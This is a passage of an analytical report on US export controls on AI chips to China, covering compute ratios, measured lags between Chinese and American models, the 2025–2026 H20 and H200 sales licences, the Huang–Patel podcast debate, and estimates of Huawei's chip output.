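The ratio never moves, because both sides multiply by the same number. Both reach the fixed capability sooner, and the small developer gains more time than the large one. The delay between them is

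Delay in years = log(ratio of compute) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

so it shrinks as shared progress speeds up, even though the large developer's advantage in compute is intact.

The two schools are therefore partly answering different questions. One is whether the United States will have the most capable models, or run far more copies of them. That depends on the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, which DeepSeek's methods did not narrow once everyone had them. The other is whether China can build a model good enough for a particular purpose, such as weapons design. Better methods reduce the computing power needed for that, whatever the ratio is, as they did for military problems in the supercomputer era. A tenfold shortage still delays China, but the delay is shorter when the field moves faster.

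Training compute also grows. If it grows 4.2-fold a year, the average McGuire gives, and methods improve fourfold, effective compute grows about 17-fold a year. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be only about ten months behind.

The assumption of equal gains does not clearly favour either side. A developer that keeps a discovery secret changes the ratio until others make the same discovery. DeepSeek published its methods, while the leading American companies now publish few of theirs, which should favour the Americans. Distillation has the opposite effect, since it helps the developer that is behind.

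### How analysts divided afterwards

Few analysts changed sides outright because of DeepSeek's models. Amodei concluded that the controls mattered more than ever. Rhodium Group held that efficiency complements compute and doesn't replace it, but also thought the chip controls had serious gaps. It thought R1 mattered mainly because it made cheap reasoning models available to everyone. The US government tightened the rules in April 2025 by stopping sales of the H20.

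Barath Harithas, who wrote the CSIS paper, thought each side was right about a different period. He projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, more than half of them Nvidia's. He put less weight on national totals than on whether China could gather enough chips for one leading developer, and he thought it could match the largest American clusters for the time being. If training a single model took millions of chips by 2030, he expected that improvisation would no longer be enough. He thought China's best answer would be algorithms that need much less compute, which would make chip controls less relevant.

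Others argued that a slightly worse model is often all a buyer needs. DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei chips in 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations wrote of it that cheap, open second-best models have great competitive value because they spread easily. Ameya Kanitkar of Larridin, a company that measures how businesses use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled about 75 percent of the engineering tasks it tracks reasonably well, at a fifth of the cost of American models. That supports the substitution view for everyday use, though he still gave American models the advantage on the hardest tasks.

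### The lag between Chinese and American models

If the controls were leaving Chinese developers badly short of chips, their models should have fallen further behind American ones. Rhodium Group reported in early 2025 that BIS officials expected this to happen as American data centres installed Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Several groups have since measured the lag by counting the months between a new Chinese model and the first American model to reach the same level.

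Kowatek's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes Amodei as saying that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index, found an average lag of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14 months. An American model ranked first throughout that period.

The US Commerce Department has its own testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. They treat models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is

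p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI (2026) judged DeepSeek's V4 Pro, from April 2026, to be similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. The tests DeepSeek chose to report implied a lag of only two months. CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from all the results, which lets it place models on one scale even when some tests are much harder than others. A model has an even chance of solving a question whose difficulty equals its ability.

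The difference comes mostly from which tests are counted. V4 Pro nearly matched OpenAI's newest model in mathematics, where both scored close to 100 percent on some tests. On a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and the OpenAI model scored 78. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests deserve more weight. CAISI is part of the department that runs the export controls, but it had committed to its list of tests in advance.

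The lag was shorter for the next Chinese model that CAISI examined. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the June 2026 model matched an American model from December 2025 overall, and one from February 2026 in cyber tasks such as attacking software. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July that models anyone can download, the best of which are mostly Chinese, were four to seven months behind in cyber tasks, down from six to ten during most of 2025. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Moonshot's October model matched an Anthropic model from June on new cyber tests.

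| Chinese model or period | Measured by | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Amodei | 7–10 |
| Average, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | About 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
| Downloadable models, July 2026 | AISI | 4–7 in cyber |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | AISI | About 4 in cyber |

The size of the lag in months depends on how it is measured. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that downloadable models trailed by 8 points on Epoch's index in early 2026. The best models had been gaining about 14 points a year on that index, so 8 points should equal nearly seven months of progress rather than four. The best models improve in jumps, so a lag measured from the date of the last jump can differ considerably from one measured along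 the trend. The blogger scaling01 gives both kinds of estimate for this reason in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

Press reports more often give the gap as a percentage of a test score, which is even harder to interpret. Caixin Global (2026) reported 2.7 percent in April, from Stanford's yearly AI Index. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence figures of 9 percent for May and 6 percent for June, down from a range of 10 to 15 percent over the year before. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. These figures can't be combined into one trend line, because a 3 percent difference on an easy test may hide a large difference on a hard one.

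The measurements consistently show that the lag had not grown by late 2026, and in cyber it had probably shrunk. That counts against the officials who expected Blackwell to widen the gap between the two countries, at least so far and for released models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, from August 2026, describes a puzzle for the American companies, which have a commanding lead in resources but cannot seem to pull further ahead. Export controls may still have a delayed effect. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in November that the lag could reach nine months because of export controls, Chinese chips that are still maturing and a crackdown on distillation.

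Chinese developers have also stayed closer to American ones than their compute alone would suggest. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released three months later. With effective compute growing 17-fold a year, a 16-fold shortage should mean a lag of almost a year, but the average lag was seven months. The estimate for GPT-5 is speculative and the growth rate is partly a guess, so the mismatch may not be real. If it is, good engineering and distillation (training on American models' answers) could each explain it. If American companies managed to prevent distillation, only the engineering would still help China.

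## Selling older Nvidia chips to China, April 2025 to November 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration adopted a policy based on the substitution view. Supporters of the policy said that if Chinese companies were going to have AI chips anyway, the United States should sell them older Nvidia chips. According to this dependence argument, Chinese developers would then keep using Nvidia's software, and Huawei would lose customers and the revenue it needs to improve. The administration tried this with the H20 and then with the much faster H200, but both times the Chinese government turned away most of the chips the United States was willing to sell.

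### The dependence argument

CUDA is Nvidia's software platform for programming its chips. Code written for CUDA does not run on Huawei's chips until someone adapts it to Huawei's platform, CANN. Adapting it takes time and introduces bugs. A country whose engineers all write for CUDA therefore has a reason to keep buying from Nvidia.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that China was getting only Nvidia's fourth-best chip, and that the aim was to have Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software built on them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, argued that selling weaker Nvidia chips to China would deprive Huawei of a huge share of the Chinese market, which it could otherwise use to grow and then compete abroad.

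In April 2026, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang made the longest case for selling to China, in *Jensen Huang*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He said that half the world's AI developers are in China and that they contribute more open models than anyone else. He argued that if they have to build for Chinese hardware, their models will run best on it, and Chinese chips will follow when those models spread to India, Africa and the Middle East. In October 2025 he had warned that policies that harm China can harm the United States as much or more (Ma 2025). Nvidia also had a lot of money at stake, since Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year, according to VectorShift.

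Ben Thompson thinks China has less reason to invade Taiwan if it depends on chips from TSMC's factories there. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, doubted that AI chips would matter much in that decision, and Miller pointed out that most of the advanced chips China buys from Taiwan are for phones and computers.

### What has to be true

The dependence argument needs three things to hold:

1. The Chinese government lets its companies buy the chips.
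2. The chips take sales away from Huawei instead of adding to them.
3. Chinese developers stay with CUDA even when a usable Chinese alternative exists.

The second condition involves a trade-off that its supporters seldom mention. The H200 has the same processing performance as the H100, and Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 60 percent of that. If Nvidia sold 100,000 H200s to China, it would take about 167,000 of Huawei's chips to do the same work.

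| Share of the H200s bought in place of Huawei chips | Sales Huawei loses (910Cs) | Compute China gains (in H200s) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 167,000 | 0 |
| Half | 83,000 | 50,000 |
| None | 0 | 100,000 |

Which row applies depends mainly on whether Huawei has chips it can't sell. If it has none, the bottom row is roughly right, and the United States has strengthened Chinese AI without weakening Huawei. Competition could still force Huawei to cut its prices, which would reduce its revenue even if it sold as many chips as before.

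### The H20

Nvidia earned $12 billion to $15 billion from its H20 chip in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). Biden's officials had discussed stopping the sales but ran out of time. The Trump administration stopped them in April 2025 with an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company that a product needs a licence without writing a new rule. Nvidia put its loss at up to $5.5 billion.

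In July the Commerce Department reversed itself and said it would grant licences. In August Trump justified the decision by saying that the H20 was obsolete and that Huawei had a similar chip. He had asked Nvidia for 20 percent of the revenue in return for the licences, and Huang bargained him down to 15. Trump also said he might allow a version of Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation, with its performance cut by 30 to 50 percent.

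Whether the H20 was obsolete depends on how the buyer used it. Heim noted projections that Nvidia would sell a million H20s, five times the number of Ascends China was expected to produce in 2025. A million H20s have about the same combined TPP as 200,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, but more than six times the combined memory bandwidth, at 4.0 terabytes a second per H20 and 3.2 per 910C. The sale would have roughly matched a year of Chinese output in training capacity and far exceeded it in inference capacity.

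Hardly any sales took place. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the H20, hidden features that would let an outsider track a chip or shut it down. Nvidia denied that there were any. The Financial Times reported in August that Chinese regulators were discouraging purchases, partly because Lutnick's remark about addiction had insulted senior officials. In September the Chinese government told companies not to buy Nvidia's products.

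Nvidia had estimated that it might ship $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025 if politics allowed, according to Fortune (2025). It actually shipped about $50 million worth, according to VectorShift. Brookings writes that Nvidia never sold any H20s after the reversal, which is slightly too strong, but Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) also reported that the company's data-centre sales to China were essentially nil.

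### The H200 licences

On 8 December 2025, after a summit with Xi and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump responded by saying Nvidia could sell a better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has almost seven times the H20's TPP, though Nvidia had already released two newer generations. The US government's share rose to 25 percent. It collects this as a tariff when the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China. It probably uses an import tariff because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

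Within days, Sacks conceded to Bloomberg that China seemed to be rejecting the chips because it wanted "semiconductor independence".

BIS issued its rule in January 2026. It required promises about customers and remote users, and it made exporters send the chips to an independent laboratory to check that they perform as the seller claims. The rule caps shipments to China at half of what American customers receive, so the allowance grows as Americans buy more. No part of the rule depends on how many chips Huawei can make, although that largely determines whether a sale displaces a Chinese chip.

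Congress was more doubtful than the president. On 21 January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill from its Republican chairman, Brian Mast, that would let Congress review and block sales of advanced AI chips to China, much as it can with arms sales. The vote did not change the law, but it showed that members of both parties wanted the power to stop these exports. A Chinese company deciding whether to build a data centre around the H200 had to consider that Congress might get that power.

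The licences then stalled in both Beijing and Washington. Emerging Technology Observatory reports that the Chinese government authorised Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to buy 400,000 H200s early in 2026, but the companies had not placed orders. Chinese officials were also considering requiring buyers to take a quota of domestic chips with every H200. In February the US State Department held up the process by pressing for tighter terms and a national security review.

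By mid-May, the US government had approved ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200, but Nvidia had not sold any to them. Trump said the Chinese had chosen not to buy: "They want to try and develop their own." In June, Brookings said American companies had zero share of China's AI chip market and no prospect of regaining their old position.

### $2.4 billion of sales, then a halt

The sales began soon after that verdict. In July the technology publication The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all. Stan (2026) reported the first shipments on 28 August in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. Nvidia was still telling investors that its forecast assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

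Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. At $30,000 each, roughly what the related H800 cost, that would be about 80,000 chips. The sales were about 2 percent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter. The estimated number of chips was also small compared with the 2 million or more that the Institute for Progress thinks China would buy in a year.

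*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reports that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each. But some 600,000, a number that comes from two unnamed people, were sitting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large imports. Hardly any of those chips can be part of the $2.4 billion, because that would mean they sold for at most $4,000 each. If the 600,000 figure is right, the Chinese government was keeping out as much computing power as a million 910Cs provide.

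The companies wanted more. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500s, graphics cards weak enough to be legal for export. At list prices, these orders were worth over $35 billion, almost fifteen times the quarter's Hopper sales, though they may not all be filled.

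On 17 November, five days after Huang resigned, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Chinese import limits, US politics or both could explain it. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, on how national security was changing the company's market. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips to China* describes growing scrutiny of its Chinese business.

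### China's debate over buying

The companies had reason to buy because without fast chips each training run takes longer and a company can serve fewer users. Even People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, ran an interview in July 2025 acknowledging that the Nvidia chip then legal for China could not meet the needs of training models with a trillion parameters, according to Emerging Technology Observatory.

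Because of the H20 ban, opponents did not trust Washington to keep allowing sales. The state newspaper Economic Daily wrote in December 2025 that temporarily loosening controls would not repair the damage from erratic American policy.

They also worried that if the supply did last, Nvidia would take the customers Chinese chipmakers needed to pay for development and find faults, just as domestic chips were starting to appear on official procurement lists. The People's Daily interview warned that Nvidia uses CUDA to lock customers in and said China had to build its own programming tools. These writers largely agreed with Sacks and Lutnick about how Nvidia's sales would affect China's industry, and gave that effect as their reason for refusing the chips.

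Brookings compares the policy to China's treatment of payment cards. In the early 2000s the government refused Visa and Mastercard licences for domestic payments, though their networks were better than the one run by the Chinese company UnionPay. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012, but Mastercard did not get a licence until 2020 and handled its first domestic payment only in 2024. Visa was still waiting in mid-2026. Shops and customers had worse service for years, but by the end of that period UnionPay was as good as its foreign rivals.

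The comparison explains the government's patience well, but it may make the gamble look safer than it is. UnionPay was trying to catch up with payment networks, which change slowly, while Nvidia brings out a faster chip every year.

Brookings also argues that Chinese officials care more about getting useful AI into factories and offices than about having the best model in the world. A model a few months behind the leaders is good enough for that, so they see less harm to China in refusing American chips than officials in Washington do.

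Chinese companies had another reason to want Nvidia's chips. Huawei competes with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in cloud computing and AI models, and none of them wants to depend on a rival for its most important equipment. Some are designing their own chips to avoid this. Alibaba released the Zhenwu 810E, a chip for both training and inference, while the H200 licences were stalled.

The limited approvals of mid-2026 were a compromise between the two camps. Developers got some H200s for training, the work Chinese chips are least suited to, and officials wanted the developers to run the finished models on Chinese processors. For the United States this was close to the worst outcome, because the H200s were used where they helped Chinese AI most and Huawei kept most of its market.

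### Huang against Patel

Dwarkesh Patel's April 2026 interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is the most direct confrontation between the two views so far. Patel said he was unsure whether selling chips to China was a good idea and was playing devil's advocate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, thought Patel mostly believed his own arguments.

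Patel began with Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had announced days earlier but was keeping from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and browser. Patel said that, by some estimates, China had about a tenth of America's computing power, so American companies would build such models first and could fix their software before anyone else found the flaws. He argued that the shortage would still matter once China could build such models too, because each copy needs chips and a million copies working as hackers would be more dangerous than a thousand.

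Huang answered that Anthropic had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity", of a type and amount readily available in China. He said Chinese companies could make up for weaker chips by connecting four or ten times as many, because they have so much electricity that efficiency hardly matters. He also said that most progress in AI comes from better algorithms, and that China has half the AI researchers. He thought the safest response to dangerous models was for American and Chinese researchers to talk to each other and agree on what not to use AI for.

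Some of his claims were doubtful. He said that 7-nanometre chips are "essentially Hopper", but Nvidia used that generation of manufacturing for the A100, and a Hopper chip such as the H100 has about three times the A100's TPP. When Patel asked how many chips Huawei had shipped, he said "millions", many times what the Commerce Department had expected for 2025. He also said that the United States has a hundred times as much compute as any other country, which is hard to reconcile with China having plenty.

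Patel then asked how Huang could claim both that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips were much better and that China would do the same things without Nvidia. Huang replied, "In the absence of a better choice, you'll take the only choice you have." The two claims are consistent as an account of the market, since Chinese companies can prefer Nvidia and still buy from Huawei when they have to.

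But it does not answer Patel's worry about security. If a buyer prefers the better chip because it gets more work done, selling that chip makes the buyer's AI more capable. Huang replied that his chips were better mainly because they were easier to program, but programmers who waste less time also build better models.

*Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* (Smith, 2026) also challenges this argument, asking why AI companies pay such high prices for Nvidia's chips if they could do as well by wiring together cheap old ones. Huang's answer is that American data centres are short of electricity, so they pay for chips that do more with each watt, while Chinese ones have power to spare. But abundant electricity only helps a country that has enough chips to use it, and Huang himself said that Chinese researchers were "limited in compute".

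The two men also disagreed about whether a few more chips would make a difference. Huang thought they would not, because China already had enough compute for the models Patel feared, and he called it childish to assume otherwise. Patel said there was no threshold beyond which more compute stops helping, because any addition lets a developer train a better model or run more copies of it.

At the growth rates used earlier for DeepSeek, a country with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about ten months behind. If imports doubled its compute, it would be about seven months behind. Those three months matter a lot if the lead is meant to give time to repair software before someone attacks it, but very little if the goal is to stay ahead for good.

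Events since then have supported Huang on one point and Patel on another. In October 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a later Mythos model on British cyber tests, so Huang was right that Chinese developers could reach that level without open access to American chips. But they reached it about four months after the Mythos model came out, and Patel wanted to protect that kind of lead.

On software, Patel objected, much as Heim had with Volkswagen, that Chinese companies came to dominate China's electric car and phone markets even though Tesla and Apple sold excellent products there. Huang replied that drivers can change brands overnight, whereas computing platforms such as x86, the family of processors used in most PCs, last for decades because so much software depends on them. Patel pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Huang said this took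 a lot of work, and that customers in poorer countries would choose whatever ran well without extra work.

Patel also objected that Chinese chips would win customers abroad only if models were adapted to them well enough to make up for manufacturing that is several generations behind. Huang said that manufacturing matters less than people think. Blackwell's transistors were about 75 percent better than Hopper's, but the whole system was 50 times better because of its design and software. If he is right, Huawei has to match Nvidia's designers and programmers as well as TSMC's factories, which makes the loss of world markets that Huang predicted less likely.

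### How the conditions held up

The first condition was mostly not met. The Chinese government discouraged H20 purchases within weeks of the American reversal, kept the H200 out for months and then let in only a small number. A defender of the policy can argue that it came too late, because after three rounds of bans since 2022 nobody in Beijing believed that American supply would last. Perhaps a country that had never faced a ban would have kept buying. But China was pursuing self-reliance before the controls, and it kept out American payment cards without a ban to provoke it.

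The first and third conditions also conflict, because the harder it is to leave CUDA, the more reason the Chinese government has to stop its companies from relying on it. Lutnick described the plan on television, but a plan to make a rival dependent works best when the rival does not know about it.

Most of the H200s that got through probably failed the second condition. Huawei put off selling its chips abroad in 2026 because it could not meet demand at home, so a Chinese company that received 10,000 H200s is unlikely to have left Huawei with 10,000 chips' worth of unsold Ascends. The condition was easier to meet in 2024, when Chinese cloud companies could buy H20s freely and bought Ascends mainly as a hedge. Neither Huawei nor its customers publish the order data needed to confirm this.

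Huang has often cited Nvidia's falling share of the Chinese market, from 95 percent to 50, as evidence that Huawei took its place. Schneider showed on ChinaTalk that Nvidia's share could fall this far without its rivals selling any more chips. If Nvidia sells 95 chips out of 100 and a government then cuts its sales to 5, its share falls to 50 percent even if its rivals sell the same 5 chips as before and buyers go without the other 90.

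The evidence on software habits is more mixed. Huang told Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek's models came out on Huawei's chips first. DeepSeek released V4 the same month, and Brookings describes it as optimised for Huawei's Ascend chips. One of China's best engineering teams can therefore do without CUDA, at least for running a finished model. Huang could fairly reply that he predicted this would happen if Nvidia had to leave China.

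Most Chinese developers have fewer engineers to spare than DeepSeek, and the H200's price on the unofficial market suggests that many still strongly want Nvidia's chips, whether for the software, for the speed or because Huawei has sold out. They can keep working in CUDA on the Nvidia chips China bought before the bans and on those that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they could remain largely dependent on CUDA even if Washington never licenses another H200.

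## Estimates of how many AI chips China can make, 2025 to 2026

Whether an H200 sold in China replaces an Ascend or adds to it depends on how many Ascends Huawei can make. Estimates for 2025 differed fourfold. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans spoke of 300,000 to 400,000. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put Huawei's output alone at 805,000. Huawei does not publish its output, so analysts infer it from the supply of wafers and memory and from guesses about how many chips fail.

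### From wafer to finished chip

The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, contains two processor dies of about 665 square millimetres each and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SMIC prints the processor dies on silicon wafers, as TSMC did for the illicit dies. A memory maker thins ordinary memory dies, stacks them and connects them with vertical wires. A packaging company then mounts the processor dies and memory stacks on an interposer, a piece of silicon with thousands of fine wires that carry data between them. A mistake at this stage can ruin two good processor dies and eight good memory stacks.

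A standard wafer has room for about 80 dies of that size. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview, McGuire gave assumptions he considered generous to China: 30 percent of the dies work, 75 percent of the packages work, and half the wafers go to AI chips. A wafer then has 24 working dies, enough for 12 chips, and nine of those survive packaging. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, which on these assumptions would be enough for 2.4 million 910Cs a year. With McGuire's pessimistic assumptions of 10, 50 and 25 percent, the same factories would make only 270,000. Even with an exact figure for SMIC's wafer capacity, an estimate of the number of chips could therefore be wrong by a factor of nine.

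Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025. It was using only a small part of its advanced capacity for Ascend chips, because phone processors are smaller and have higher yields, but it could shift wafers from phone processors to Ascends. Memory was a harder problem because CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was very good at ordinary memory but had shipped little HBM and had not yet bought all the tools it needed to convert its production lines.

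### McGuire's comparison with Nvidia

In his December 2025 assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire tried to account for the uncertainty by assuming that Huawei would make more chips than almost anyone had reported. He took the specifications of future chips from the roadmaps that Nvidia and Huawei had published that year, and multiplied each chip's TPP by the number he expected the company to make. His median case for Huawei followed the higher public estimates, and his high case doubled them. He assumed that Nvidia's output would grow by 50 percent a year after doubling in 2025.

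| Year | Huawei chips, median case | Huawei chips, high case | Nvidia chips | Huawei's compute as share of Nvidia's, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 4.5 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 6.75 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 2 million | 4 million | 10.1 million | 2% |

In the high case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its share still falls by more than half because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. In the median case, its share falls to 1 percent. McGuire estimated that the best American chip had about five times the total processing performance (TPP) of Huawei's best at the end of 2025, and expected the ratio to reach seventeen in the second half of 2027.

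He had told ChinaTalk that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027. Even at the generous yields he assumed, making them would take 11 million wafers. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for just under a million advanced wafers in 2027.

The seventeen-fold ratio is less certain than the shares. It depended on Nvidia shipping its Rubin Ultra chip in 2027, but Epoch AI cites reports that the densest Rubin Ultra systems have been delayed to 2028 and that Nvidia may cut their memory. Epoch now expects Rubin Ultra to have between nine and eighteen times the performance of its Huawei rival. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reported in September that Huawei had brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months. McGuire had expected the 960 at the end of 2027.

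McGuire suspected trouble at SMIC because the Ascend 950, Huawei's chip for 2026, has a lower TPP than the 910C, about 8,000 compared with almost 12,700. Epoch gives a similar but more favourable explanation, that Huawei shrank the two dies from 665 to about 400 square millimetres so that more of them would work.

Once Huawei has to rely on SMIC, it probably gets more computing power from each wafer by making the Ascend 950, which has smaller dies, than by making the 910C, even though the 950 is a weaker chip. At the defect rate Epoch uses for Huawei's phone processors, about 18 percent of the larger dies would be flawless, compared with 35 percent of the smaller ones. A wafer also has room for about 143 of the smaller dies, so it yields around 50 good ones instead of 14. That is enough for 25 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs, and the 950s have more than twice the combined TPP.

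Schneider objected on ChinaTalk that Huawei doesn't have to match Nvidia's output to meet Chinese needs, because Huawei supplies only China while Nvidia supplies most of the world. McGuire agreed this was a fair question. He thought China could perhaps support a real competitor if it concentrated its chips in one company, though the rest of its AI industry would be short of chips.

### The memory calculation

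HBM gives a simpler estimate, because a finished 910C needs eight stacks however many processor dies SMIC can print:

910Cs = HBM stacks ÷ 8 × packaging yield

Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gave a best guess of 7 million for all Chinese makers together. It calls these "dies", but its arithmetic works only if they are whole stacks. It also assumed that 70 percent of packaged chips would work. For scale, the table compares both results with Colossus, the Memphis campus of Elon Musk's company xAI. In December 2025, McGuire described Colossus as the largest data centre in operation, with the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. The conversion uses his ratio of five 910Cs to one B300, which was then Nvidia's best chip.

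| HBM stacks made in China in 2026 | Finished 910Cs at 70% yield | B300-equivalents | Compared with Colossus (about 69,000 B300-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 175,000 | 35,000 | About half |
| 7 million | 612,500 | 122,500 | About 1.8 times |

A year of Chinese memory production would equip half of one American campus under the lower estimate and almost two under the higher one. The United States was already building larger campuses.

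SemiAnalysis gets 250,000 to 300,000 chips from its estimate of 2 million memory stacks because it does not subtract packaging failures. McGuire attributes a similar figure for 2025 to SemiAnalysis, but Patel and colleagues forecast the drop for 2026, when the foreign memory would have run out.

Patel and colleagues count 13 million stacks of foreign HBM that China bought before the American ban took effect, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. About 7 million arrived in the month between the announcement of the ban and the date when exporters had to comply. That is as much HBM as AI Frontiers expected China to make in all of 2026, enough for about 600,000 910Cs. The ban worked much as intended, but the grace period delayed its effect by more than a year.

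Patel and colleagues also estimated that Huawei would have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM for all its available processor dies.

### The case that China can make enough

People who expect buyers to find other suppliers mostly accept that Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* argues that China may never match the leading American companies, but that it only needs enough local compute to keep its AI work going if foreign chips become harder to get.

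Paul Triolo makes the fullest version of this argument in a 2026 podcast interview, AI Proem's *Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*. He said the controls had obviously stopped China from making chips on a par with Nvidia's, but that comparing individual chips was too narrow. In his view, the controls had forced Chinese companies to work together on the whole system, from tools and packaging to networks and software, and Huawei was especially good at the optical links that connect chips over long distances. He also thought Chinese models were only two or three months behind American ones, a shorter lag than most measurements show, and doubted that such a gap mattered.

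#### Larger clusters and more electricity

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips so they work as one machine, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that a CloudMatrix could do about 1.7 times as much computation as Nvidia's rack at the time but drew 3.9 times the power. It therefore used about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same work. As Huang argued, China has enough electricity to run less efficient systems like this one.

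A still larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, can connect 8,192 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but warns that the SuperPoD's chips, unlike Nvidia's 72, cannot all communicate at full speed. Data going to a distant chip passes through several shared links that may be congested, so programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips. Models like DeepSeek's, which divide their work among many small experts, suit this arrangement fairly well.

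McGuire largely conceded the point about clusters. When he worked on these estimates in the US government, he and his colleagues assumed that China could combine any number of chips without losing performance. But he argued that Huawei could not make enough chips to fill many clusters. Even in his high case, it would finish fewer than 5,000 CloudMatrix systems and about 600 SuperPoDs by 2027, compared with almost 300,000 Nvidia racks. A SuperPoD has as many chips as 114 of those racks, so the comparison is a little unfair, but his main point holds.

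#### Other designers and more factories

Huawei's best-known Chinese competitor is Cambricon, which McGuire says hoped to sell 300,000 chips in 2026. Its best chip had 80 percent of an A100's performance, so 300,000 of them would equal about 12 percent of the compute Huawei made in 2025 in McGuire's high case. Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller company, doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 processors, according to Reuters. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have chip design teams, and DeepSeek wants to have one.

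Having more chip designers does not increase output if they all depend on the same factories. Triolo described designers competing for SMIC's wafers, including one start-up whose promised allocation was cut after a large internet company offered more money. Designers also compete for memory. Epoch assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM will fall from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in 2028 as other companies take more.

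New factories would help all of them. Triolo expected SMIC to expand its advanced capacity within about six months, perhaps doubling it. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers whether this extra capacity, combined with advanced packaging, could make up for SMIC's older manufacturing process. More wafers would certainly lift a limit on phone processors and on AI chips that use ordinary memory, but they would help less with chips that need HBM until CXMT catches up.

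#### LogicFolding

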